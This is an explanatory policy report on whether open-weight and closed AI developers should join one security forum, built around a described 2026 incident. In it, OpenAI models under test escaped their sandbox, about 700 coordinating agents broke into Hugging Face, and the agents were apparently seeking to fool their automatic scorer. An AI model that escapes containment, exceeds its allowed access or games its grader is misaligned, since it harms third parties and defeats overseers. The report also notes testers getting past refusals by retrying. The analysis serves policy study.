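# Bringing rival AI developers, open and closed, into one forum on AI security

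## Frontier developers, open weights and the incident that raised the question

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. In 2026 several groups proposed that these competing companies agree on common security rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their strongest models but keep the models themselves private. Meta and the chip maker Nvidia have published models for anyone to download, and both have argued publicly against restricting this. Only some of the proposals brought all five companies into one forum.

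The question became urgent in July 2026, when models OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face then analysed the attack with a Chinese model that anyone can download, because the American models it tried first refused to do it. Both sides of the argument over downloadable models found support in these events.

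### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

The AI models at issue are files of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until a model handles language, code or images well. Anyone with enough computing power can run a model if they have its file, so it matters a great deal who has it.

A closed model runs on servers that its developer or a licensed host controls, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. Shivam, in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, likened using such a model to renting a car without permission to look at the engine. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights and cannot take them back.

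Suppose a company wants a model to read through an intruder's commands after a break-in. If it uses a closed model such as Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, it sends its records to someone else's servers, where a filter may reject them. The developer can monitor the traffic, suspend the account, and change or withdraw the model. If the company uses GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing firm Z.ai, it can download the model and run it on its own machines. SAN reports in *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited* that the licence permits unrestricted commercial use and requires no registration. The company can also retrain the model and remove any refusals Z.ai trained into it. Z.ai cannot see or stop any of this, even when the person who downloads the model is the intruder.

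"Open-source AI" has a stricter meaning, although companies often use the term for any model with public weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also publish the training code and describe the training data well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. In the example, the company could then find out what its model had learned from and train a near-copy. Few well-known models qualify. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* reports that when volunteers tested the definition, EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's OLMo passed, while Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not. The Open Source Initiative calls these results a learning exercise, not a certification. Still, if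 a forum wrote its rules for "open-source" models in the strict sense, they would not cover most of the models under debate.

### The companies

"Frontier" describes a model's capability, not how a company distributes it. In their analysis of the state's bill on the subject, legislative staff at the California State Assembly described frontier models as the largest and most powerful AI systems. The term "frontier developer" can therefore include a company that publishes its weights and exclude one that sells a small closed model.

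The terms "open" and "closed" are safer to apply to models than to companies, because some companies release both kinds. Anthropic is the clearest example of a closed developer, since it keeps the weights of Claude private. OpenAI keeps most versions of GPT closed but has released some open weights. Google sells Gemini as a closed model but publishes the weights of its Gemma family, which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says people have downloaded more than 300 million times. Meta became known in the field for its open-weight Llama models. SpaceXAI, which other sources call xAI, has said it plans to publish the weights of its Grok models.

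Many of the open models that American companies release are not their best. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, observed in November 2025 that the United States and China each had roughly twenty laboratories releasing good open models, but that many of the American models were smaller and had more restrictive licences. The strongest recent open models discussed here, GLM 5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, are Chinese. Perrigo (2026) estimated in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that open models in general were three to six months behind the closed frontier. On that estimate, a rule that covers only closed models would not stay useful for long.

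Nvidia is an unusual party because it makes its money from chips, though it also publishes its own models, weights and data. Its larger stake, as Bluewin points out, is in selling hardware. Every developer trains and runs models on the kind of hardware Nvidia sells, so a more varied and open market means more potential buyers. Nvidia has also made itself the political organiser of the open-weight side. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter defending open weights in his first post on X, and three days later the company launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition to build and share open security tools.

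### What "security" and "consensus" can mean

People in this debate use "security" for three different problems, and open weights bear differently on each.

One concern is theft of models. A closed developer's weights are its product, and someone who copies them has in effect obtained an open-weight model without the owner's consent. Developers that publish their weights don't face this problem, but there is still a dispute over whether distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, can be theft. Anthropic alleged in June 2026 that operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to draw 28.8 million exchanges out of Claude in six weeks, according to Shivam. Alibaba denied it. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Huang circulated and Microsoft published, treats distillation as a normal engineering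 technique and calls for targeted laws to deal with unlawful extraction. Rivals who agree to "prevent theft" may therefore still disagree about when distillation counts as theft.

Publishing a model's weights makes the most difference to misuse by people. Closed developers fight misuse with refusals, monitoring and account bans, but all of these can fail. Anthropic, for example, has disclosed that attackers used Claude in a state-linked espionage campaign. With an open-weight model, by contrast, users can remove the refusals, and nobody is monitoring them.

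Models can also take unauthorised actions, which neither the developer nor the user asked for. The remedies are containment, limited permissions and close monitoring. A developer needs these before release as much as after, whatever it later decides to do with the weights.

"Consensus" has an equally wide range of meanings. The weakest form is a shared statement, such as the July open letter, which had about 25 signatories when Fortune (2026) reported on it and more than 270 by 3 August, including Meta, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic. Signing committed nobody to anything, and Google and OpenAI signed without joining Nvidia's alliance. Alliance members are asked to contribute code, research or models, but membership creates no legal obligation either. A voluntary guideline is more specific. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes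 a draft under which companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence, so that others could learn which controls keep failing. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary, although six companies signed it alongside the president.

Law is the most binding option. California's SB 53 of 2025, as CalMatters summarises it, requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a framework for managing the risks of their frontier models. It applies to every company that meets the definition, whether or not the company agreed to it. A standard that members of a body accept as a condition of belonging is more binding than a guideline but less binding than a statute, and most of the difficulty in designing a forum lies in this middle category. For such a forum, a security consensus means agreement among competing developers on minimum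 rules against theft, misuse and unauthorised actions. Agreement in opinion is much easier to reach. When Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July that mandatory safety testing was "close to a consensus", he meant that many people had come to support the idea, although no rival developers had agreed on a text.

### The breach at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. To measure their full ability, it ran them without the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products, in an isolated environment with almost no connection to the outside. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. Without being told to, the models got onto the open internet and from there into Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached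 a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site.

Hugging Face detected and announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) dates the start of the main attack to 8 July and its peak to between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI got in touch as a customer worried about its own data. An internal OpenAI tool raised an alert on 19 July, staff found evidence on 20 July that their own models were responsible, and the company said so publicly on 21 July. OpenAI's first statement said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which is true but omits that the discovery came after Hugging Face's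 announcement. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's technical report of 26 August shows that staff had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

The explanation of motive changed too. In July OpenAI said that the models were looking for the answers to their test. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the events of 7 to 13 July. They identified about 1,200 agents, meaning separate running copies of the models, that had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack. They concluded that the agents could by then produce answers that looked right, and went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automatic scorer into accepting them. This is a bigger problem for common rules based on test results, because the models were trying to undermine the grading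 itself.

### Why Hugging Face used GLM 5.2

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort real signals from daily noise, flagged an intrusion. Staff then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent this material to leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked it because it consisted of real attack commands. The filters could not tell someone investigating an attack from someone mounting one. The team switched to GLM 5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials it contained, inside the company.

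Later accounts gave the model a larger role than Hugging Face did in its disclosure, which mentions using it only for forensic analysis. Perrigo wrote that Hugging Face could detect the intrusion only by using the Chinese model, and NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* credits GLM 5.2 with helping to contain it. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised defenders to vet and prepare a capable model of their own before they need it.

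Political pressure to prevent misuse had helped to make the filters strict, which contributed to the refusals Hugging Face met while dealing with an unauthorised action by a model. In June the Trump administration had used export controls to block distribution of two Anthropic models after reports that users could get round the safeguards on one of them (Forlini, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026).

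### How each side cited the case

Advocates of open weights pointed out that a closed developer's models had done the damage and that an open-weight model had helped to clear it up. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, told Forlini that such models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, said that guardrails had impaired the defence and that limits on American models only made the country less competitive. Nvidia used the episode as its main argument for the alliance.

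The first point is weaker than it looks, because the models broke out during an internal test with their filters off, and a developer that intended to publish its weights would have to run the same kind of test. The breach suggests that keeping weights private is not enough to make a model safe, but it does not show that publishing them is safer. The second point is sound but incomplete. Defenders need a model that will not refuse them in an emergency, and open weights provide one. A closed developer can also provide one by vetting defenders in advance, and OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to such a programme, but a vetted customer must still send its data to someone else's servers.

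People who worry about open weights see the same events as a preview of what downloadable models will do. If those models trail the frontier by a few months, as Perrigo reported, then models able to do what OpenAI's did will soon be available to people who can strip their safeguards, and no one will be able to trace or destroy every copy. This forecast depends on the gap staying short and on defenders failing to use that time. Discussing the alliance in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, Gene Moody of the security firm Action1 made the related point that once a model runs in isolation, its safety controls are just more software the user can alter.

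Amodei published his statement on 27 July, the day Nvidia launched the alliance, and did not discuss the breach in it. He denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open-weight models and said that banning their use by American businesses would do nothing about bad actors. But he disputed the letter's claim that broad access favours defenders. He argued that in biology, an attacker with a capable model might move quickly while a defence took years. He wanted mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to settle the question case by case. The Hugging Face breach also complicates that proposal, because OpenAI's models caused the damage during such a test.

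## Whether open-weight competitors need to be in the room

Amodei's proposal would cover every sufficiently capable model because a government would impose it, whereas a forum of companies covers only those that agree to join. The forum can do without Meta and Nvidia if its aim is for members to take care in their own laboratories. It needs them if its aim is to limit the release of dangerous models, because a single absent developer could release one anyway.

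### Weakest links

Suppose four developers each train a model that can write working exploits, meaning code that breaks into a system through a flaw in its software. Three put their models behind strict filters, and the fourth publishes its model's weights. A criminal will use the fourth model, so the other three developers' filters protect almost nobody.

The economist Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gave this situation its name. He was writing about public goods, which benefit everyone in a community whether or not they helped to pay. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what each person contributes. Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. If x₁ to xₙ are the individual contributions and X is what the community ends up with, the cases are:

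- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = the smallest of x₁ … xₙ
- Best shot: X = the largest of x₁ … xₙ

Limits on releasing a dangerous capability come close to the weakest-link case. Containing agents during tests is closer to summation. If OpenAI had kept its agents inside their test environment in July, Hugging Face would have escaped that attack however careless other developers were. Incident reports also add up, because readers can learn something from each one. A tool for spotting an agent that is trying to escape is nearer to best shot, since everyone can use the best one once its maker shares it. Protection against theft is a mixture, because each developer's security protects its own models, but a thief who wants any capable model only has to find the worst-protected company that has one.

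Real cases rarely match Hirshleifer's exactly. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) treats his cases as extremes and describes "weaker-link" goods between them, where effort above the lowest level still adds something. Release limits probably fit this description better than the strict weakest-link case, because a criminal who can't use the closed models has to find hardware for the open one and may have to settle for a worse model.

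In a weakest-link problem, one careless participant can spoil the result for everyone, yet Hirshleifer concluded that people undersupply weakest-link goods much less than ordinary ones. When contributions add up, each person can hope that others will cover for them, but nobody can make up for the weakest contribution, so anyone who cares about the result has a reason to do their part. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in experiments where the players moved in turn. The results matched the theory, which predicts the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best shot, where only the largest contribution counts.

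This is only reassuring if the participants want the result about equally. The economist Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, modeled what happens in computer security when they don't. Each participant gains a value v if the system holds, and each unit of its effort has a cost c. Each matches what the others do up to a ceiling, which is lower when c is high relative to v. Say that one developer's ceiling is 10 and another's is 4. If the second does 3, the first also does 3, because any further effort is wasted. Every matching pair from 0 to 4 is stable, including the one where neither does anything. A forum can help the two get from 0 to 4, since each only needs to be confident that the other will act too. But it can't get them to 10 unless someone raises what the reluctant developer would lose from a failure or lowers its cost of taking precautions.

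### Restraint that rivals do not match

Anthropic has already tried making a commitment that did not depend on its rivals. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

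Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a "collective action problem" as the reason, because the overall risk depends on several developers. If one paused while the others carried on, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This is close to Hirshleifer's weakest link. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of its rivals from a more ambitious list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to follow alone.

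An appendix sets out when Anthropic would still hold back a highly capable model. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes the lead is significant. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good. The appendix contains no promise to delay if a close rival can't make such an argument, so one careless developer at the frontier is enough to release Anthropic from the commitment. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and version 3.4, dated 8 July, still includes an appendix on competitors.

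The change is evidence that Anthropic expected restraint to fail if rivals did not match it, which is weaker than evidence that such restraint did fail. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it fears, where one developer pauses and the rest don't, "has not yet arisen". Rivals were only part of the explanation. In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also blamed tests that could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could build alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

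One Anthropic executive put more weight on competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". That explanation also suits Anthropic's commercial interests. Still, the policy is now public, and anyone who wants Anthropic to commit to a delay has to show it that its closest rivals are taking similar care. A convener therefore has reason to invite every developer near the frontier, whether or not it publishes weights.

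### Rules that closed developers write alone

Anthropic's recommendations also show how a rule can shut out open-weight developers without mentioning them. One recommendation covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The developer should make a strong argument that neither use of its products nor theft of its weights will make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require precautions against theft, along with either limits on the model's behaviour that are hard to get round or quick detection of misuse.

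A company that publishes its weights can do almost none of this, because it gives up control over how people use the model. It would have to argue instead that the model lacks the dangerous ability. Anthropic's rule may well be right, but Meta or Nvidia could still see it as an attempt by competitors to prohibit a way of doing business that those competitors don't depend on.

Restrictions on access to capable models already arouse suspicion. When Nvidia launched its alliance, Infosecurity Magazine reported, it argued that the right response to the Hugging Face breach was "not to deny defenders access to capable open systems". *The Hugging Face hack*, a think-tank analysis from ORF Middle East, objects that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the most cyber-capable American models, and that nobody drawing up such a list can know who will be attacked next. If OpenAI, Google and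 Anthropic agreed among themselves to restrict open models, people who share these views would see their suspicions confirmed, whatever the three companies intended.

Open-weight developers who helped write the rule could propose ways of meeting it that suit their models. For example, they might offer evidence that they had kept dangerous material out of the training data, or agree to an outside audit before publishing a model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists training and auditing among the areas where methods for reducing the risks of open models already exist. Taking part would also make it harder for these companies to dismiss the rule as a rival's. The same reasoning applies to Nvidia's alliance, which started without Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.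 Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at the firm Exabeam, told Infosecurity Magazine that the major frontier developers "need to be at the table".

This argument about legitimacy gives open-weight developers a claim to be heard on the rules that affect them, but it doesn't show that rules written with them would protect the public better.

### How many months restraint buys

Leaving open models out of a rule also creates a gap in protection. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the framework does not cover open models so far. A simple calculation gives the resulting loss of protection in months.

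Suppose the members of a forum build a model with a dangerous new capability in January and agree to withhold it for 12 months. An outsider's open-weight models trail theirs by 4 months, so in May the outsider publishes a model with the same capability, which anyone can download. Even if the members withhold theirs until the following January, the public gets the capability after 4 months instead of 12.

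More generally, if the members withhold a capability for H months and the closest outsider trails by L months, the public goes without it for min(H, L) months, the shorter of the two. This is the weakest-link formula with time in place of effort. When the lag is 4 months, extending the hold from 12 months to 24 adds no protection, and the members could shorten it to 4 without losing any, which would give them eight more months of sales. Persuading only the second-closest outsider to join also has no effect, because the closest one still publishes in May.

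The result depends heavily on the lag, L. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores on many benchmarks into one index of capability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged 4 months. It would have averaged 6 months if Epoch had required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's. Epoch had previously found an average lag of 3 months for January 2023 to October 2025.

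On another general measure, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put GLM 5.2 at 3.4 months behind the first closed model to reach the same score. The strongest closed model at the time scored well above both.

AISI's July 2026 evaluation covered only cyber skills. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or reverse-engineering a program, GLM 5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 months before it. AISI also had the models plan and carry out whole attacks on simulated company networks. One attack had 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM 5.2 got as far in that attack as a closed model almost 7 months older.

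Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the newest figure, from 16 October, which is a lag of 6 to 7 months in cyber capability, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the fifteen or so benchmarks in Epoch's cyber index mostly test how well a model can construct exploits.

| Measured by | Models or period | Ability | Lag in months |
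|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 |
| AISI | Open models released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| yaroslavvb | GLM 5.2, June 2026 | General | 3.4 |
| AISI | GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

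By the October figure, a 12-month hold on a cyber capability delays it by only 6 to 7 months, and the members waste the other 5 or 6. The change from July to October doesn't show that the gap widened, because AISI and Epoch used different tests.

The true lag may be longer than most of these figures. Epoch notes that open models tend to score lower on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Closed developers also keep some of their strongest models unreleased, and Epoch's index can't include those.

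An average can also hide sudden jumps. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large advances that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed in April 2026. CAISI, the US Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, judged GLM 5.2 significantly less capable on cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a similar finding from a joint AISI and CAISI test, although Kimi K3 did better than GLM 5.2.

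Withholding a model might itself lengthen the lag. All of these measurements come from a period when closed developers sold access to most of their strong models, so outsiders could train on the outputs. Outsiders cannot distil a new capability if the members let nobody use it. The size of this effect is unknown, but it could mean the 4 months in the example is too pessimistic.

Other evidence suggests that the gap matters less than it appears to. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not adjust its set-up to get the best out of them. An attacker also doesn't need the best model if a slightly older one is good enough, and Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that drove Anthropic's growth.

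None of the figures covers biology, where Amodei expects attackers to have the largest advantage over defenders. AISI says its cyber results do not support conclusions about other capabilities.

How much a lag of 4 or 7 months helps depends on how people use it. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. A hold that also keeps defenders out would waste that time. The fixes also have to reach users. Epoch reported on 29 October that GLM 5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but not yet shipped into working one-click exploits, at roughly $1,000 each. The Next Web quotes a critic of open release who points out that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

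Once the window closes, attacks may also get cheaper. AISI put the cost of one long run on its simulated networks at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

### What Meta and Nvidia would change

The strongest open-weight models in these measurements are Chinese. In Epoch's data from May, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, while gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 140.8. That difference of about 11 points is larger than the average 8-point gap between the best open and closed models.

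Suppose Z.ai trails the forum's members by 4 months and the best open models from Meta and Nvidia trail by 9. A 12-month hold on releases would be effective for only 4 months, until Z.ai published a comparable model, even if Meta and Nvidia joined the forum and kept every promise. Their membership would add nothing to a release limit while a Chinese developer is closer to the frontier and continues to publish.

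American open models could become the closest to the leading closed models if other Chinese developers followed Alibaba, which already keeps some of its models closed. Epoch lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a programming interface. Meta could also close the gap by publishing a stronger model. Its Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026 but has kept closed, scores 155.1 on Epoch's index, almost level with the 155.3 of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. Had Meta published the weights, the lag between open and closed models would have shrunk to about two months at most. Meta's agreement to release limits would therefore achieve little now, but it would matter a great deal if Meta decided to publish its best model.

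The case for inclusion is stronger on containment and incident sharing. A company that trains models as capable as Muse Spark has to test them, and agents that escaped from Meta's laboratory could do as much damage as those that escaped from OpenAI's. If Meta adopts a good containment rule, it removes one possible source of accidents, whatever happens in China. The number of lessons from shared incidents also grows quickly with membership. If three companies each share one near miss a year, each learns from two others, for a total of six lessons. With five companies, the total is twenty. The gain would be smaller if the incidents resembled one another or members left out the embarrassing parts.

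Nvidia has more to offer as an organiser of defenders than as a developer near the frontier. Its alliance launched with nearly 40 companies, including Microsoft and Cisco, and its members are working on ways to identify and isolate AI agents. One good isolation tool could serve everyone, and its builders would do better work if closed developers told them how agents had escaped from OpenAI. Nvidia and its partners could share the tools without agreeing to any limit on publishing weights.

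### The case for a smaller group

Opponents of a large forum can draw on the same theory. Varian showed that adding participants makes a weakest-link system less reliable when their costs differ, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom precautions are very expensive. Adding participants doesn't change reliability if they are all identical.

Suppose three companies would accept holds of 12, 10 and 8 months. The longest hold they can all sign is 8 months. If a fourth company joins that would accept only 3 months, the longest hold everyone can sign falls to 3. If the closest outsider is 4 months behind, adding the fourth company reduces the public's protection from 4 months to 3.

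But in Varian's model, the reluctant participant weakens the system through its conduct, and it continues to do so even if it is left out of the forum. Suppose the fourth company is the closest outsider, with an open model only 2 months behind. While it stays out, the 8-month rule gives the public 2 months. If it joins and obeys a 3-month rule, the public gets 3. Admitting a reluctant company to an agreement on release limits makes sense if that company would otherwise publish first, but much less sense if someone else would.

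Strict containment rules at three companies are worth having however lax a fourth company is. Weakening those rules to gain a member could easily do more harm than good. Instead, every company could accept a minimum, and the willing ones could hold themselves to a stricter rule.

A small group can also act sooner, and others may follow. Varian found that when one participant in a weakest-link system moves first and the rest can see what it did, all of them settle on the highest level of effort that the most reluctant one will match, rather than staying at zero while each waits for the others. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) finds more generally that suitable institutions can produce more cooperation on weaker-link goods than participants would reach on their own.

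Anthropic's policy is an example of a developer going first. By the company's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the 2023 version, and some developers added biological-weapons filters like Anthropic's. California, New York and the European Union later began to require published frameworks. Anthropic did this without a forum or anyone's permission. However, it describes the safeguards it had introduced by then as feasible at reasonable cost. It withdrew its promise to pause, which would have cost far more. On this evidence, a leader can get rivals to adopt measures that cost them little, but there is little reason to expect them to adopt expensive ones.

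Going first can even backfire when security depends on the sum of everyone's effort. In Varian's model of that case, the first mover may do nothing and leave the work to someone else. If that first mover is the participant that gains most from each unit of effort, the work falls to one that gains less, and total effort is lower than if both had acted at the same time. A founding group could have this effect if it made only vague promises on incident reporting and left the useful disclosures to others.

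### Developers outside the United States

Even if all six companies that signed the White House Accord joined the forum, they could not bind Moonshot AI, Z.ai or Mistral, a French developer that publishes weights. David Sacks used a version of this point to argue against strong federal regulation, telling Fox Business in May 2026 that "the real issue is not what the American labs do". Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground* reports his prediction that Chinese models, and models from other developers, would have advanced cyber capabilities within about six months. Epoch's experiment with Firefox, published in October, suggests he was roughly right about the timing. American rules could still be useful, since American models broke into Hugging Face.

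Many governments and companies elsewhere also want open models to remain available. ORF Middle East argues that American restrictions moved the frontier of open release to China without curtailing attacks. It adds that building cyber defences on open models may be the only realistic near-term option for most states and businesses. They would have little reason to support an agreement among American companies that took this option away.

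China is building its own institutions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed the agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, with tentative headquarters in Shanghai. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology also called in July for organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for testing AI models. If these efforts succeed, Chinese developers will have less need to join a forum that American companies designed.

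Chinese developers have made safety commitments before. Z.ai, then known as Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and that December 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary commitments organised by a national industry alliance. The effect on what these companies release is harder to see. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped the British and American testers with exploit development and offensive operations without resistance. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by trying again a few times. The commitments suggest that Chinese companies will discuss safety, but they are weaker evidence that the companies would hold back a model.

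Sacks thought the United States and China might agree on cyber standards because neither wants "rogue actors" to misuse AI, though he expected the results to be limited while each country still had to protect itself against the other. In September 2026, Axios reported, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and the American announcement included a channel for AI incidents. Agreeing to report incidents is easier than agreeing on release limits because it does not require a country to give up a model or let a rival get ahead. A forum of companies could supply technical detail for such a channel, but only governments could decide what to pass on.

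European developers are easier to invite. France brought Mistral together with Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the G7 summit in June. American companies may still have some influence over Chinese developers that stay away, through the platforms that host those developers' models.

A forum can also learn about developers that never join. Because Z.ai publishes its weights, AISI and CAISI could test GLM 5.2 without access from the company. Forum members could use such tests to decide how long to withhold a new capability from everyone except defenders. They could start with the 6 to 7 month lag that Epoch found for cyber in October, and shorten the hold if an open model caught up sooner, since anyone could then download the same capability.

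## Earlier panels and pledges, 2023 to June 2026

Most of the companies a convener would invite have worked together before. Between July 2023 and June 2026 they signed two sets of public pledges, joined two industry bodies and sat on a government board. In June 2026 some of their chief executives proposed a new standards body to the G7. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part every time, while Meta and Nvidia each missed at least one. None of these efforts produced a security standard that a developer had to follow.

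### Pledges to the White House and at Seoul

In July 2023 President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nvidia was among eight more companies that signed that September. The commitments included testing models before release and protecting the weights of proprietary and unreleased models. Companies could still choose to publish their weights, so Meta could sign and continue its open releases. The text created no body to interpret the commitments and no penalty for ignoring them, and compliance varied widely between companies. The Biden administration left office in January 2025.

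The British and South Korean governments asked AI companies for further commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that companies signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments promised not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce. Each company would set its own thresholds for unacceptable risk and publish a framework explaining how it would stay below them.

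Sixteen companies signed the commitments at first, including Meta, xAI, Mistral and Z.ai (then Zhipu AI). MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, the start-up Magic and two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows no additions after that date. No other effort of the period had Meta, Nvidia and Chinese developers on one list, although DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did not sign.

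The commitments do not set a common standard because each company chooses its own thresholds. For example, one developer might withhold any model that can break into a company's network unaided, while another withholds only models that could shut down a power grid. The second could then publish a model like one the first is withholding without either company breaking its commitment.

Many companies were also slow to publish their frameworks. A version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* from around March 2025 listed published frameworks from eleven of the twenty signatories. Nvidia, Mistral and all three Chinese companies had not yet published one. Nvidia had signed only weeks earlier, but Mistral and Zhipu had most of a year to prepare one. The governments did not appoint anyone to judge the frameworks' contents, so in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, nobody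 was responsible for deciding whether its new policy still met the Seoul terms.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, four of the seven companies that met Biden, founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) within a week of the meeting, as AIwire's *Frontier Model Forum* reported. The FMF is a non-profit that works on severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Nvidia and xAI are not members.

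According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, an executive director runs the organisation, representatives of the member companies oversee it, and the companies' fees pay for it. It does not lobby. Its *Annual Report* (2025) lists the six board members, most of whom work on policy or public affairs for their companies. OpenAI's board member, for example, is its head of national security policy. Operating revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year, an average of $500,000 per member company.

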